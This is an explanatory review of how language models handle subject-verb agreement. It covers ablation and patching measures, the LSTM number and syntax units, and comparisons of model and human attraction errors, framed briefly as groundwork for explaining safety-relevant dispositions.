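# Redundant and partial mechanisms for grammar in language models, and what they imply for explaining safety-relevant dispositions

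## Agreement, rules and how a component's role is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Engineers build one by training a neural network, a large system of adjustable numbers, to predict a great deal of text, and the network learns grammar from this training rather than from rules that someone wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how a trained network produces its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this matters for oversight and safety, because an account of the internal computation might reveal reasoning steps that a model never puts into words. But the dispositions that matter most for safety, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests or to deceive, are hard to define and even harder to score. Grammar has agreed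 right answers, so it is a good subject for testing how short an explanation of a network's behaviour can be.

Subject-verb agreement has long been the test case. In English, a third-person present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". In "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb is singular because the subject is "key", even though the plural "cabinets" is closer to the verb. A noun like "cabinets", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor, and people make agreement errors with attractors too.

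According to Yao, Boguraev and colleagues in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), any system that gets such sentences right must register the subject's number, carry it to the place where the verb comes, and select the matching verb form. The first step depends on working out which noun belongs to which verb, a requirement that Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues identify in *Under the Hood* (2018).

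### The rule and two shortcuts

The grammatical rule depends on the structure of the sentence. The verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, however far back that noun is. Two cruder heuristics usually give the same answer but fail in predictable cases.

One heuristic makes the verb agree with the last noun before it. It fails on "the key to the cabinets", where it yields "are". The other makes the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence. It fails on "The bankers knew the officer smiles", an example from Marvin and Linzen (2018), *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, where it yields "smile". Each heuristic gets the other's example right, but both fail on "The bankers knew the officer near the cars smiles".

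Such sentences are rare in ordinary text. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a network to predict the number of a verb from only the nouns before it, in order. On sentences from Wikipedia, it erred in only 4.2 to 4.5 per cent of cases. About 95 per cent of agreement can therefore be predicted from the sequence of nouns alone, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a model follows the rule. Sentences with attractors are the informative ones, because copying the number of the last noun always fails on them. They also matter for learning, and *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) counts them as positive evidence for the structural rule in a model's training text.

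### Two kinds of network

The early work on agreement used recurrent networks, which take in a sentence one word at a time and update a fixed-size internal state as they go. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Each of its units has a memory cell with a value C, and three gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word t:

C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × new(t)

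output(t) = o(t) × tanh C(t)

The forget gate f controls how much of the old value the cell keeps, the input gate i controls how much new information enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell's value the rest of the network receives. The function tanh squeezes the value into the range from −1 to 1. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) describe how a single unit could handle agreement with these gates. When the unit reads "key", the input gate opens and the cell takes on a value for "singular". While it reads "to the cabinets", the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate stays near 1, so the value persists. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. They then found two units that work much like this.

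Virtually all modern language models are transformers instead, as Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. It starts out as a learned code for the token, and every layer of the network adds to it:

stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

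Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. A head moves information between positions. For example, it can take information from the stream at "key" and add it to the stream at "cabinets", where the model predicts the verb. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons that act on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by the result. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

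*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Information added by one layer persists unless a later layer deletes it. This design allows duplication, since ten heads can add the same information about grammatical number to the same place. It also doesn't reserve any part of the model for grammar. Yao and colleagues located a small agreement circuit in pythia-1b, which is tiny by current standards but still has 128 heads and about 131,000 MLP neurons.

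A component here is any part of a network that you can intervene on. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a feature that a second network has learned to pick out of the activations. An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input. A circuit is a set of components that someone claims carries out a given behaviour.

### Removing and swapping activations

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, to see what the model does without that component. Zero is a poor choice of value because later components may rely on the activation's usual average, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They got noisy results with zeros and instead used the component's mean over a reference set of sentences, which removes what varies between those sentences and keeps what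 is constant. For instance, a mean over sentences with singular and plural subjects removes the subject's number but keeps the information that a noun is there.

Patching is more selective than ablation, which disturbs everything a component was doing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To study agreement, a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, letting everything downstream recompute. The two sentences differ only in the subject's number, so any shift in the model's preference between "is" and "are" comes from number information passing through that component.

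The shift has a name, the indirect effect. For some measure m of the output, it is

indirect effect = m(with one component patched) − m(without patching)

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define m as the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, use the relative change in the ratio of the two probabilities, so their effect sizes are on a different scale.

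Yao and colleagues build their measures on the agreement gap:

G = average of log [ p(correct verb) / p(incorrect verb) ]

Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.02 after "The key to the cabinet". The ratio is 20, and the gap is its natural logarithm, about 3.0. A gap of zero means that both forms are equally likely. When two sentences form a pair, the numerator is always the probability of the verb that suits the unaltered sentence (the base). A model that gets agreement right therefore has a negative gap on the other sentence (the source), here −3.0. The actual average gaps for pythia-1b on sentences of this type are +3.48 for the base and −3.48 for the source.

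Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears under mean ablation:

necessity = [ G(base) − G(ablated) ] / G(base)

If ablating a head lowers the gap from 3.0 to 0.6, its necessity is 2.4/3.0, or 80 per cent. Sufficiency is how far patching the component alone takes the model towards the other sentence's answer:

sufficiency = [ G(base) − G(patched) ] / [ G(base) − G(source) ]

If patching the same head takes the gap from 3.0 to −1.5, its sufficiency is 4.5/6.0, or 75 per cent. Leaving the model with no preference for either verb counts as 100 per cent necessity but only 50 per cent sufficiency, because sufficiency is measured over the whole distance to the opposite answer.

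Neither number determines the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy circuits. If an output requires both A and B, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one achieves nothing. If either A or B is enough, disrupting one changes nothing, and restoring one is sufficient. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so by the removal test her throw made no difference. Language models have backup heads that, like Billy's rock, contribute little until the main heads are removed.

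For whole circuits there are two further measures. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

faithfulness = [ m(circuit only) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(full model) − m(nothing) ]

where "nothing" means that every component is ablated. Take a full model with a gap of 3.0, which falls to 0.2 with everything ablated and to 2.3 with only the circuit running. The circuit's faithfulness is 2.1/2.8, or 75 per cent.

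Completeness concerns what the circuit leaves out. Marks and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, measure it by ablating the circuit and using the faithfulness formula to calculate how much of the behaviour the other components sustain. A perfect circuit therefore scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness. Wang and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike whichever of the circuit's parts are removed from both. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which suffices for the behaviour, one of them alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete. It fails the test because, when all of it is removed from both, the model can still produce the behaviour using the other circuit.

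Papers define and measure terms such as faithfulness and necessity differently, so their percentages cannot be compared without checking the definitions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as a divergence between two probability distributions, so a lower score is better, and treats necessity and completeness as the same thing. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses a circuit's faithfulness as the test of sufficiency. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure necessity by patching, while Yao and colleagues use averages.

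### Four properties that come apart

Reports that a network's grammar is "messy" conflate four claims. A mechanism may be distributed (many components carry it, each contributing little), redundant (components can replace one another), heuristic, or long-tailed (a short explanation covers most of the behaviour but leaves out many small contributions). Four invented mechanisms, each with exactly one of these properties, show that none of the properties implies another. All four have a gap of 3.0 on simple sentences.

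In a first hypothetical case, a thousand neurons all track the true subject's number, and each adds 0.003 to the gap. Ablating any one of them has no visible effect, but they are not redundant, because half the neurons produce only half the gap. A single sentence can still describe what they all do.

Suppose the thousand neurons are replaced with two heads that both copy the subject's number, and either head alone can hold the gap at 3.0. This mechanism is redundant and highly concentrated. Ablating components one at a time would reveal no effect in either network. Only joint removal distinguishes the two, because the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons removed, whereas with the heads it stays at 3.0 until both are gone.

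A heuristic can have a very simple mechanism. Suppose a model chooses its verb using a single neuron that stores only the number of the last noun. On "The key" and "The keys", the neuron scores 100 per cent for both necessity and sufficiency, but after "The key to the cabinets" the model wrongly answers "are". Causal measures show where a behaviour comes from on the sentences tested, but they cannot by themselves show that the model uses the right procedure.

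For the long tail, suppose one head carries the subject's number and supplies 2.4 of the 3.0 gap. The remaining 0.6 comes from three hundred neurons, each handling a fact about particular words, such as that "police" takes a plural verb. The facts are all correct, and none substitutes for another. Unlike the thousand interchangeable-looking neurons above, each of these neurons needs its own description.

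Real networks can combine these properties in less obvious ways. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 on 14 of 16 prompts, but ablating them cut the probability of the predicted word fivefold or more on only 11. So for some prompts, a small circuit was enough, yet the model could still manage largely without it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models separate living from non-living things, reports nearly the reverse. The circuits that sufficed were often large, yet ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested. The size of a circuit therefore depends on which measure it has to satisfy.

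Many parts with small individual effects can also together account for most of a behaviour. Marks and colleagues studied a circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like does") and raised their threshold for including a part until a person could label every part that remained. The resulting circuit had 86 parts and a faithfulness of 0.21. The rest of the behaviour depended on parts whose individual effects fell below the threshold.

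### What counts as a compact explanation

A compact explanation is a short description that predicts what the model will do on new inputs and under intervention. A full list of the network's weights is too long to qualify, even though it predicts everything the model will do. "The model agrees verbs with their subjects" is short, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing an attention head.

Testing on new inputs matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it. The last-noun neuron would pass any number of tests on two-word sentences. Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on other constructions and on sentences from Wikipedia, but they still do not claim it is the complete mechanism. Intervention matters because a circuit can perform well and still respond differently from the full model when heads are removed. Wang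 and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for a task in which the model must supply the right one of two names, and it retained 87 per cent of the full model's performance. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, and found some that made their performance differ by nearly as much.

By this standard, three of the four invented mechanisms have compact explanations. "Either of two heads copies the subject's number" and "a thousand neurons each add a little for the subject's number" each take one line and correctly predict the outcome of every ablation. The description of the last-noun neuron is the shortest, and it predicts the model's mistakes as well as its successes. The long-tailed network is a partial exception, because one sentence accounts for four-fifths of its gap but the last fifth takes three hundred more sentences.

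## What agreement errors show

The simplest evidence about how a model handles agreement is the pattern of its mistakes. Since 2016, researchers have compared these mistakes with the predictions of simple heuristics and found that word frequency and nearby nouns influence models' choices. The errors are much weaker evidence about the mechanism behind that influence.

### Error rates from 2016 to 2019

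Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and trained a small LSTM on 9 per cent of them. The network received the words before the verb and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. Its overall error rate was 0.83 per cent. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5 per cent for singular subjects and 5.4 per cent for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6 per cent. A network that simply copied the number of the last noun would have had much higher error rates.

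When the attractor was inside a relative clause, the network's error rate was 9.9 per cent if the clause opened with a word like "that" and 25 per cent if it had no opening word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The network also wrongly predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", possibly because "drives" can be a plural noun.

An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, making errors on 6.78 per cent of sentences overall and scoring below chance on the hardest ones. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network agreement. Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) found otherwise in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained a better-tuned LSTM on next-word prediction, and it did nearly as well on the same attractor sentences as the network trained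 explicitly on number, so the earlier failure was due to the particular models rather than the training task.

Gulordava and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM relied on meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose the right verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. The researchers therefore replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, which turned "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" into "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The LSTM's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 74.1 per cent in English (on a set built from only 41 original sentences) and from 92.1 to 85.5 per cent in Italian. Italian speakers who took the same test dropped by a similar amount, from 94.5 to 88.4 per cent. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words scored 43.4 per cent on the English nonsense, about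 the same as always picking the more common verb form. Meaning helped the LSTM, but most of its success didn't depend on it.

Early transformers scored close to perfect on natural sentences. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested BERT, a transformer that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. BERT chose the right verb in 96 to 97 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences, whether they had one attractor or four, but in only 80 to 83 per cent of the nonsense sentences. These scores are only loosely comparable with those of the LSTMs, because BERT had more training text and could see the words after the verb. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) covered more languages and kinds of agreement, and reported that accuracy still fell slightly with distance and with the number of distracting nouns.

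### Splitting the average

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked the scores for each type of sentence separately through training. They used transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters and did ten training runs for each size. Their sentences had either a subject alone ("The athlete") or a subject and a second noun ("The athlete near the bikes"), in every combination of singular and plural.

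At first the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject. "Is" occurs about 2.1 billion times in their training text and "are" about 0.8 billion times. With other verbs they preferred the plural form, which was again the more common one: "know" outnumbers "knows" by about twelve to one. Between roughly steps 128 and 512 of training, the models began to make the verb agree with the noun just before it. Accuracy on "are" jumped where that noun was plural, and accuracy on "The athlete near the bikes" fell sharply. After that, accuracy improved in all conditions.

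Such a change can leave the average score unchanged. In the four conditions with two nouns, a model that always answers "is" gets the two with singular subjects right, and a model that copies the number of the last noun gets the two with matching nouns right. Both score 50 per cent, although they give different answers on half the sentences.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how often single words occur, then pairs of words, then longer sequences. As evidence, they report that verbs whose singular form takes up two tokens went through the same phases later, as expected if the model needs more context to predict the ending. However, they call the work exploratory and leave open whether the models track short sequences or gain a more general ability to use longer contexts. The last phase is also ambiguous, because the subject was always the first noun in these sentences.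 A model that switched from matching the verb to the last noun to matching it to the first would improve in the same way as one that had learned the agreement rule.

### Whether surface cues explain success

French allows a test of several heuristics at once. In *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2023) compared ordinary subject-verb agreement with the rarer agreement between a past participle and its object. In "les chats que Noûr a adoptés" ("the cats that Noûr adopted"), the participle "adoptés" is plural because its object, "chats", comes before it. In linguistic theory, the participle gets its number through the relative pronoun "que", although on the surface it looks like a verb agreeing with a distant subject.

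For each sentence, they counted how many of five heuristics gave the right answer:

- the number of the first noun
- the number of the closest noun
- the number of the closest word marked for number
- the number of the noun before the closest "que"
- the majority number among the preceding words

The transformer scored 98.9 per cent on subject-verb agreement and 94.6 per cent on participle agreement, even though only 0.35 per cent of its training sentences contained the participle construction. Accuracy on both tasks fell as fewer of the five heuristics worked. But when none of them worked, the transformer was still right most of the time, whereas an LSTM fell below chance. The heuristics therefore can't account for all of the transformer's success.

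The decline is also weaker evidence for heuristics than it seems, because a sentence on which all five cues fail usually has several misleading nouns, and a model that applied the correct rule with an unreliable memory would also do poorly on it. Similar declines do not imply a shared mechanism either. Li and colleagues blocked the transformer's attention to selected words and found that it processed the two types of agreement differently, each broadly in line with linguistic theory.

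Another argument for heuristics is that models do better on common words. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested whether this means that a model lacks a general notion of number. They added two new words to Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and showed it pictures of one imaginary creature or several. The captions were the same for both words, so only the pictures showed which was singular. Training changed only the vectors that represent the two words. The model then chose the correct verb form for the new nouns more often than chance with zero to three attractors, though less accurately than for real nouns.

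The model cannot have learned which verbs go with these words by seeing them together, so a frequency effect is compatible with a general category of number. The result does not show how the model finds the subject, because the subject was again always the first noun.

Tests of larger models on nested sentences are harder to interpret. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the agreement between "man" and "holds" sits inside the agreement between "keys" and "are". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews a dispute over such sentences. Lampinen (2024) objected that people in these experiments receive instructions, while the models had received none. With two example sentences in the prompt, a large model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures, and eight examples raised its accuracy further. Some of the earlier errors therefore came from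 the test conditions.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked comprehension questions about sentences with one to six nested clauses. Some sentences described plausible events and others absurd ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell from about 80 per cent with one nested clause to between 24 and 52 per cent with six. The average accuracy advantage for plausible sentences grew from almost nothing to over 9 percentage points. Versions that reasoned before answering were more accurate. The three models appear to rely more on meaning as the structure gets harder, but the questions did not test agreement, and newer models have since replaced all three.

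### Comparison with human errors

Over decades of studying agreement errors in people, psychologists have found that some attractors cause more errors than others. A model that made the same errors in the same places might be using a similar process. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen (2024) repeated six human experiments with LSTMs and with GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019. The LSTMs and GPT-2 each matched only some of the human findings, and they matched different ones.

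| Finding in people | LSTMs | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | Yes | Yes |
| Attractors in prepositional phrases cause more errors than those in relative clauses | No | No |
| An attractor closer in sentence structure matters more than one closer in word order | Opposite | Yes |
| After "the boy or the girls", the verb tends to follow the nearer noun | Yes, but weaker | Yes, but weaker |
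| "The gang on the motorcycles" gets more plural verbs than "the gang near the motorcycles" | No | No |
| A direct object attracts less than a noun after a preposition | No | Yes |
| A noun outside a relative clause can attract the verb inside it | Yes | Only with singular subjects |
| Attraction is stronger in ungrammatical sentences | Yes | No |

A model's overall accuracy did not predict how closely its pattern of errors matched that of people. In the experiment with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, the LSTMs often erred on more than half the trials with an attractor, people on fewer than 15 per cent, and GPT-2 on at most 7.7 per cent. Yet GPT-2's pattern of errors in this experiment was no closer to the human pattern than the LSTMs' was. The training text also affected the errors, as LSTMs trained on Wikipedia showed a different pattern from those trained on the *Wall Street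 Journal*.

von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, ran a broader test on eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, which rises roughly in line with the time people take to read it. With prepositional phrases, the models resembled people. The wrong verb in "The slogan on the posters were" was on average 2.4 bits less surprising than in "The slogan on the poster were".

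No model, however, reproduced the human pattern in relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer wants to promote", where the distracting noun comes before the subject. Results also differed between models. Ten of the eleven assigned "want" a higher probability after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". Copying the first noun's number or confusing the two nouns in memory would have the opposite effect.

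### One rule or several heuristics

Psychologists do not usually conclude from people's attraction errors that people lack the agreement rule. On one leading account, the verb triggers a memory search for its subject, and the search sometimes retrieves a similar noun instead. On this account, people have a single rule, and the errors come from memory retrieval. Models could make attraction errors for the same reason, or because a last-noun heuristic competes with the rule.

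For many sentences, the two explanations make exactly the same predictions. Let s be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and let n be the same for the last noun. Suppose one model has two separate mechanisms, a strong one that follows the subject and a weak one that follows the last noun:

preference for the singular verb = 2.4s + 0.6n

Suppose another has one attention head that looks for the subject, but imperfectly, so that 80 per cent of its attention goes to the subject and 20 per cent to the other noun:

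preference for the singular verb = 3.0 × (0.8s + 0.2n)

The formulas are equal, so both models have an agreement gap of 3.0 when the nouns match and 1.8 when they differ. No measurement of their outputs on these sentences could distinguish them.

Accuracy, the usual measure, is even less informative because it records only which verb has the higher probability. Both hypothetical models would score 100 per cent, which would hide the attractor's effect. A model that gives the right verb 51 per cent of the probability also scores the same as one that gives it 99 per cent. Arehalli and Linzen avoid this by using the probabilities as simulated error rates.

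Some sentences can distinguish between some versions of the two accounts. In "The threat to the presidents of the company", a pure last-noun heuristic uses only "company". But "presidents" may disrupt a memory search more, because it is closer to the verb in the structure of the sentence. Arehalli and Linzen found that the noun closer in word order had the larger effect in LSTMs, while the structurally closer noun had the larger effect in GPT-2. GPT-2 also showed much less attraction in "The waitress who sat the girls" than in "The waitress who sat near the girls", although the last noun is the same. A last-noun heuristic alone can't explain either GPT-2 result. However, one could always add another heuristic, and the memory account is also flexible because it doesn't specify in advance which properties of a noun guide the search.

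Attraction is stronger in ungrammatical sentences, which seems to be more decisive evidence of when the error arises. If readers stored the wrong number for the subject before they reached the verb, a wrong verb should become easier to read and a right verb harder to read by similar amounts. People show mainly the first effect, which suggests that the error arises when the verb prompts them to search memory for its subject. Arehalli and Linzen apply this reasoning to their LSTMs and attribute part of the error to the final step, where the network scores possible verbs.

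However, the asymmetry can arise simply because surprisal is logarithmic. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.02 after a singular subject, and the reverse after a plural one. If an attractor makes the model give 5 per cent weight to treating a singular subject as plural, the probabilities become 0.381 and 0.039. "Are" becomes about 0.96 bits less surprising, while "is" becomes only 0.07 bits more surprising. The only error is in how the model stored the subject's grammatical number, yet the effect on surprisal is almost fourteen times larger for the ungrammatical verb.

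Von der Malsburg and Padó point out a third explanation, that models may have learned to imitate the attraction errors people make in writing. Searching the training text for such errors would test this.

Intervening inside the model is the most direct way to distinguish one imperfect mechanism from two competing ones. In the first hypothetical model, removing the last-noun mechanism would leave a gap of 2.4 on every sentence, with or without an attractor. The second model has no separate last-noun mechanism to remove, and ablating its single head would eliminate both correct agreement and attraction.

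## Switching off single units in a recurrent network

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for agreement mechanisms in an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The network has two layers of 650 units and had no training specific to agreement. Lakretz and colleagues fixed the activation of each of the 1,300 units at zero, one unit at a time, and measured the network's accuracy on several sets of sentences.

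Most of the sentences came from templates. The simplest was "the boy greets the guy", and others added one or more adverbs. The hardest put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy". Each template had 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns, so an ablation's effect could not come from a few particular words.

### Two units out of 1,300

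Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the hard sentences when switched off. Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones.

| Sentences | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |
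| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy / the boys | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | Little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than 10 per cent.

Zero has a clear meaning as a replacement value here, though it is often a poor choice. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) explain in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* that the singular and plural units each stay near zero between a subject of the opposite number and its verb. Setting unit 988, the singular unit, to zero after "the boy" therefore gives it roughly the value it would have after "the boys". After "the boys", the unit is already near zero, so the ablation changes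 almost nothing.

Removing unit 776 does damage even when both nouns are plural, while removing unit 988 does little when both are singular. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a likely reason in the same network. Their method separates the part of each activation that comes from a chosen phrase from the rest, which includes the constants that the network adds in its gates whatever the input. When they kept only these constants' contribution, the network chose the singular verb 98.8 per cent of the time after phrases like "the boy near the cars" and every time after phrases like "the boys near the car".

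The network thus uses singular verbs by default and needs information from the subject to produce a plural one. This is surprising, because the plural verbs in the test were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. No single unit is responsible for the default, so ablating units one at a time is unlikely to reveal it.

### How the gates hold a number

The table applies the LSTM equations to unit 988 as the network reads "the boy near the cars greets". At each word, the cell keeps the fraction f of its old value and adds the fraction i of the new value. The values are invented but follow the pattern Lakretz and colleagues measured, in which a negative value stands for a singular subject.

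| Word | Forget gate f | Input gate i | New value | Cell C | Output gate o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.90 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.14 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.14 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.14 | 1 |

At "boy", the closed forget gate erases the cell's previous value, and the open input gate writes −0.9. From the next word on, the forget gate stays open, so the cell keeps its value. The input gate does not close completely until one word later. The researchers guess that this helps with compound nouns. In "the car keys", the number belongs to "keys", and a gate that closed immediately after "car" would block it.

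At "cars", the input gate multiplies the new value by zero, so the attractor adds nothing to the cell. The network has to predict the verb next, so the output gate opens and passes on tanh(−1.14), or −0.81. The unit has negative connections to singular verbs and positive ones to plural verbs. With connections of −0.5 and +0.5, it would add about 0.4 to the score of "greets" and subtract about 0.4 from the score of "greet". If the gates had repeated their settings from "boy", the cell would have ended at +0.9 and favoured "greet".

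The mechanism therefore depends on the timing of the gates, which requires information about the structure of the sentence. To find units with this information, the researchers fitted a regression that used the activity of all the units to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. It explained 85 per cent of the variance, and a small group of units had unusually large weights. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, stays positive from the subject to its verb, even when two other nouns and two other verbs come in between, and then drops sharply.

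Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units. Its weights to the forget gates of 776 and 988 are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 standard deviations below it. While 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut, so the number units keep the number they have stored. When 1150 turns negative after the verb, they can store the number of a new subject.

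The evidence for this part of the account comes mostly from the connections between units, and less from ablation. Ablating the syntax units as a group reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, though for "the boys near the car" the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). But ablating 1150 alone, as the researchers had done with each of the 1,300 units, had no effect comparable to removing 776 or 988, so other units probably help to control the gates.

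### A cruder code beside it

Ablating any single unit did little harm to the network's performance on sentences like "the boy probably greets the guy", so the network must also store number somewhere else. To find out where, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise the subject's number from the activity of all units except 776 and 988 when the subject appears. They then applied it at later words in sentences with an attractor.

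The classifier worked well up to and including the word before the attractor. At the attractor, its score fell to about zero, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it was consistently wrong. The rest of the network had replaced the subject's number with that of the latest noun.

The researchers found ten "short-range" units in the second layer that behave this way and, like the two "long-range" units, have separate connections to singular and plural verbs. Switching off all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than switching off random groups of ten.

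The network still gets easy sentences right when any one unit is switched off, because all the number units favour the same verb form. After "the boy probably", unit 988 and the short-range units all favour "greets", so the others can make up for whichever one is missing. After "the boy near the cars", the short-range units favour "greet", and only 988 reliably favours "greets". Whether a mechanism is redundant therefore depends on the inputs, and an experimenter who tested only easy sentences would have concluded that no unit mattered.

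The backup is also imperfect on some sentences without a second noun. After "the boys openly and deliberately", removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent, so distance alone seems to weaken the short-range code. Accuracy also misses any damage that narrows the gap in probability between the correct and incorrect verb forms without reversing it.

A last-noun heuristic does not fully describe the network's behaviour after ablation either. If the network relied only on the last noun without unit 776, its accuracy on "the boys near the car" should drop to nearly zero. It dropped to 48 per cent, so other influences must still favour the plural. One candidate is the network's output layer. Jumelet and colleagues found that its constants favour plural verbs, which are more common.

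### Where the errors come from

Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units were almost always right, even on sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units sometimes outweigh the long-range ones. If so, attraction errors in this network come from competition between two mechanisms rather than from one unreliable memory. However, the observation was informal, and they ablated the short-range units only on easy sentences. If competition causes the errors, the same ablation should improve accuracy on sentences with attractors.

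Giulianelli and colleagues reached a different view of the same LSTM. They trained classifiers to predict the subject's number from the activations of whole layers. The classifiers were less accurate on sentences that the network got wrong than on those it got right, and this difference was already present at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The researchers then shifted the activations slightly just after the subject, moving a classifier's prediction towards the correct number, before the network processed the rest of the sentence. This raised the network's accuracy on the natural sentences from Gulordava and colleagues' test from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent.

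The correction removed about a third of the errors, which suggests that many of them begin when the network stores the subject poorly. Competition later in the sentence could still explain some of the remaining two-thirds. The studies also used different sentences and methods. Wikipedia sentences have more complicated subjects than "the boy", and a classifier that reads a whole layer mixes the long-range units with the short-range ones.

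Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial heuristics cannot fully explain agreement in an LSTM. The ablations support this, because the network's ability to ignore an attractor depends heavily on two units whose gates follow the structure of the sentence. But the same experiments show that the network also contains a last-noun heuristic, which contributes to correct answers on most ordinary sentences.

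### A prediction about nested sentences

The account makes a prediction about sentences with one long dependency inside another, such as "The boys that the father near the trees watches know the farmers". The long-range units store "plural" at "boys" and must keep it until "know", so they can't also store the number of "father", which the network needs for "watches". The short-range units switch to plural at "trees". The network should therefore get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, although the outer verb is much further from its subject. In "The boys that the father watches know the farmers", "watches" directly follows "father", so the short-range units might be enough.

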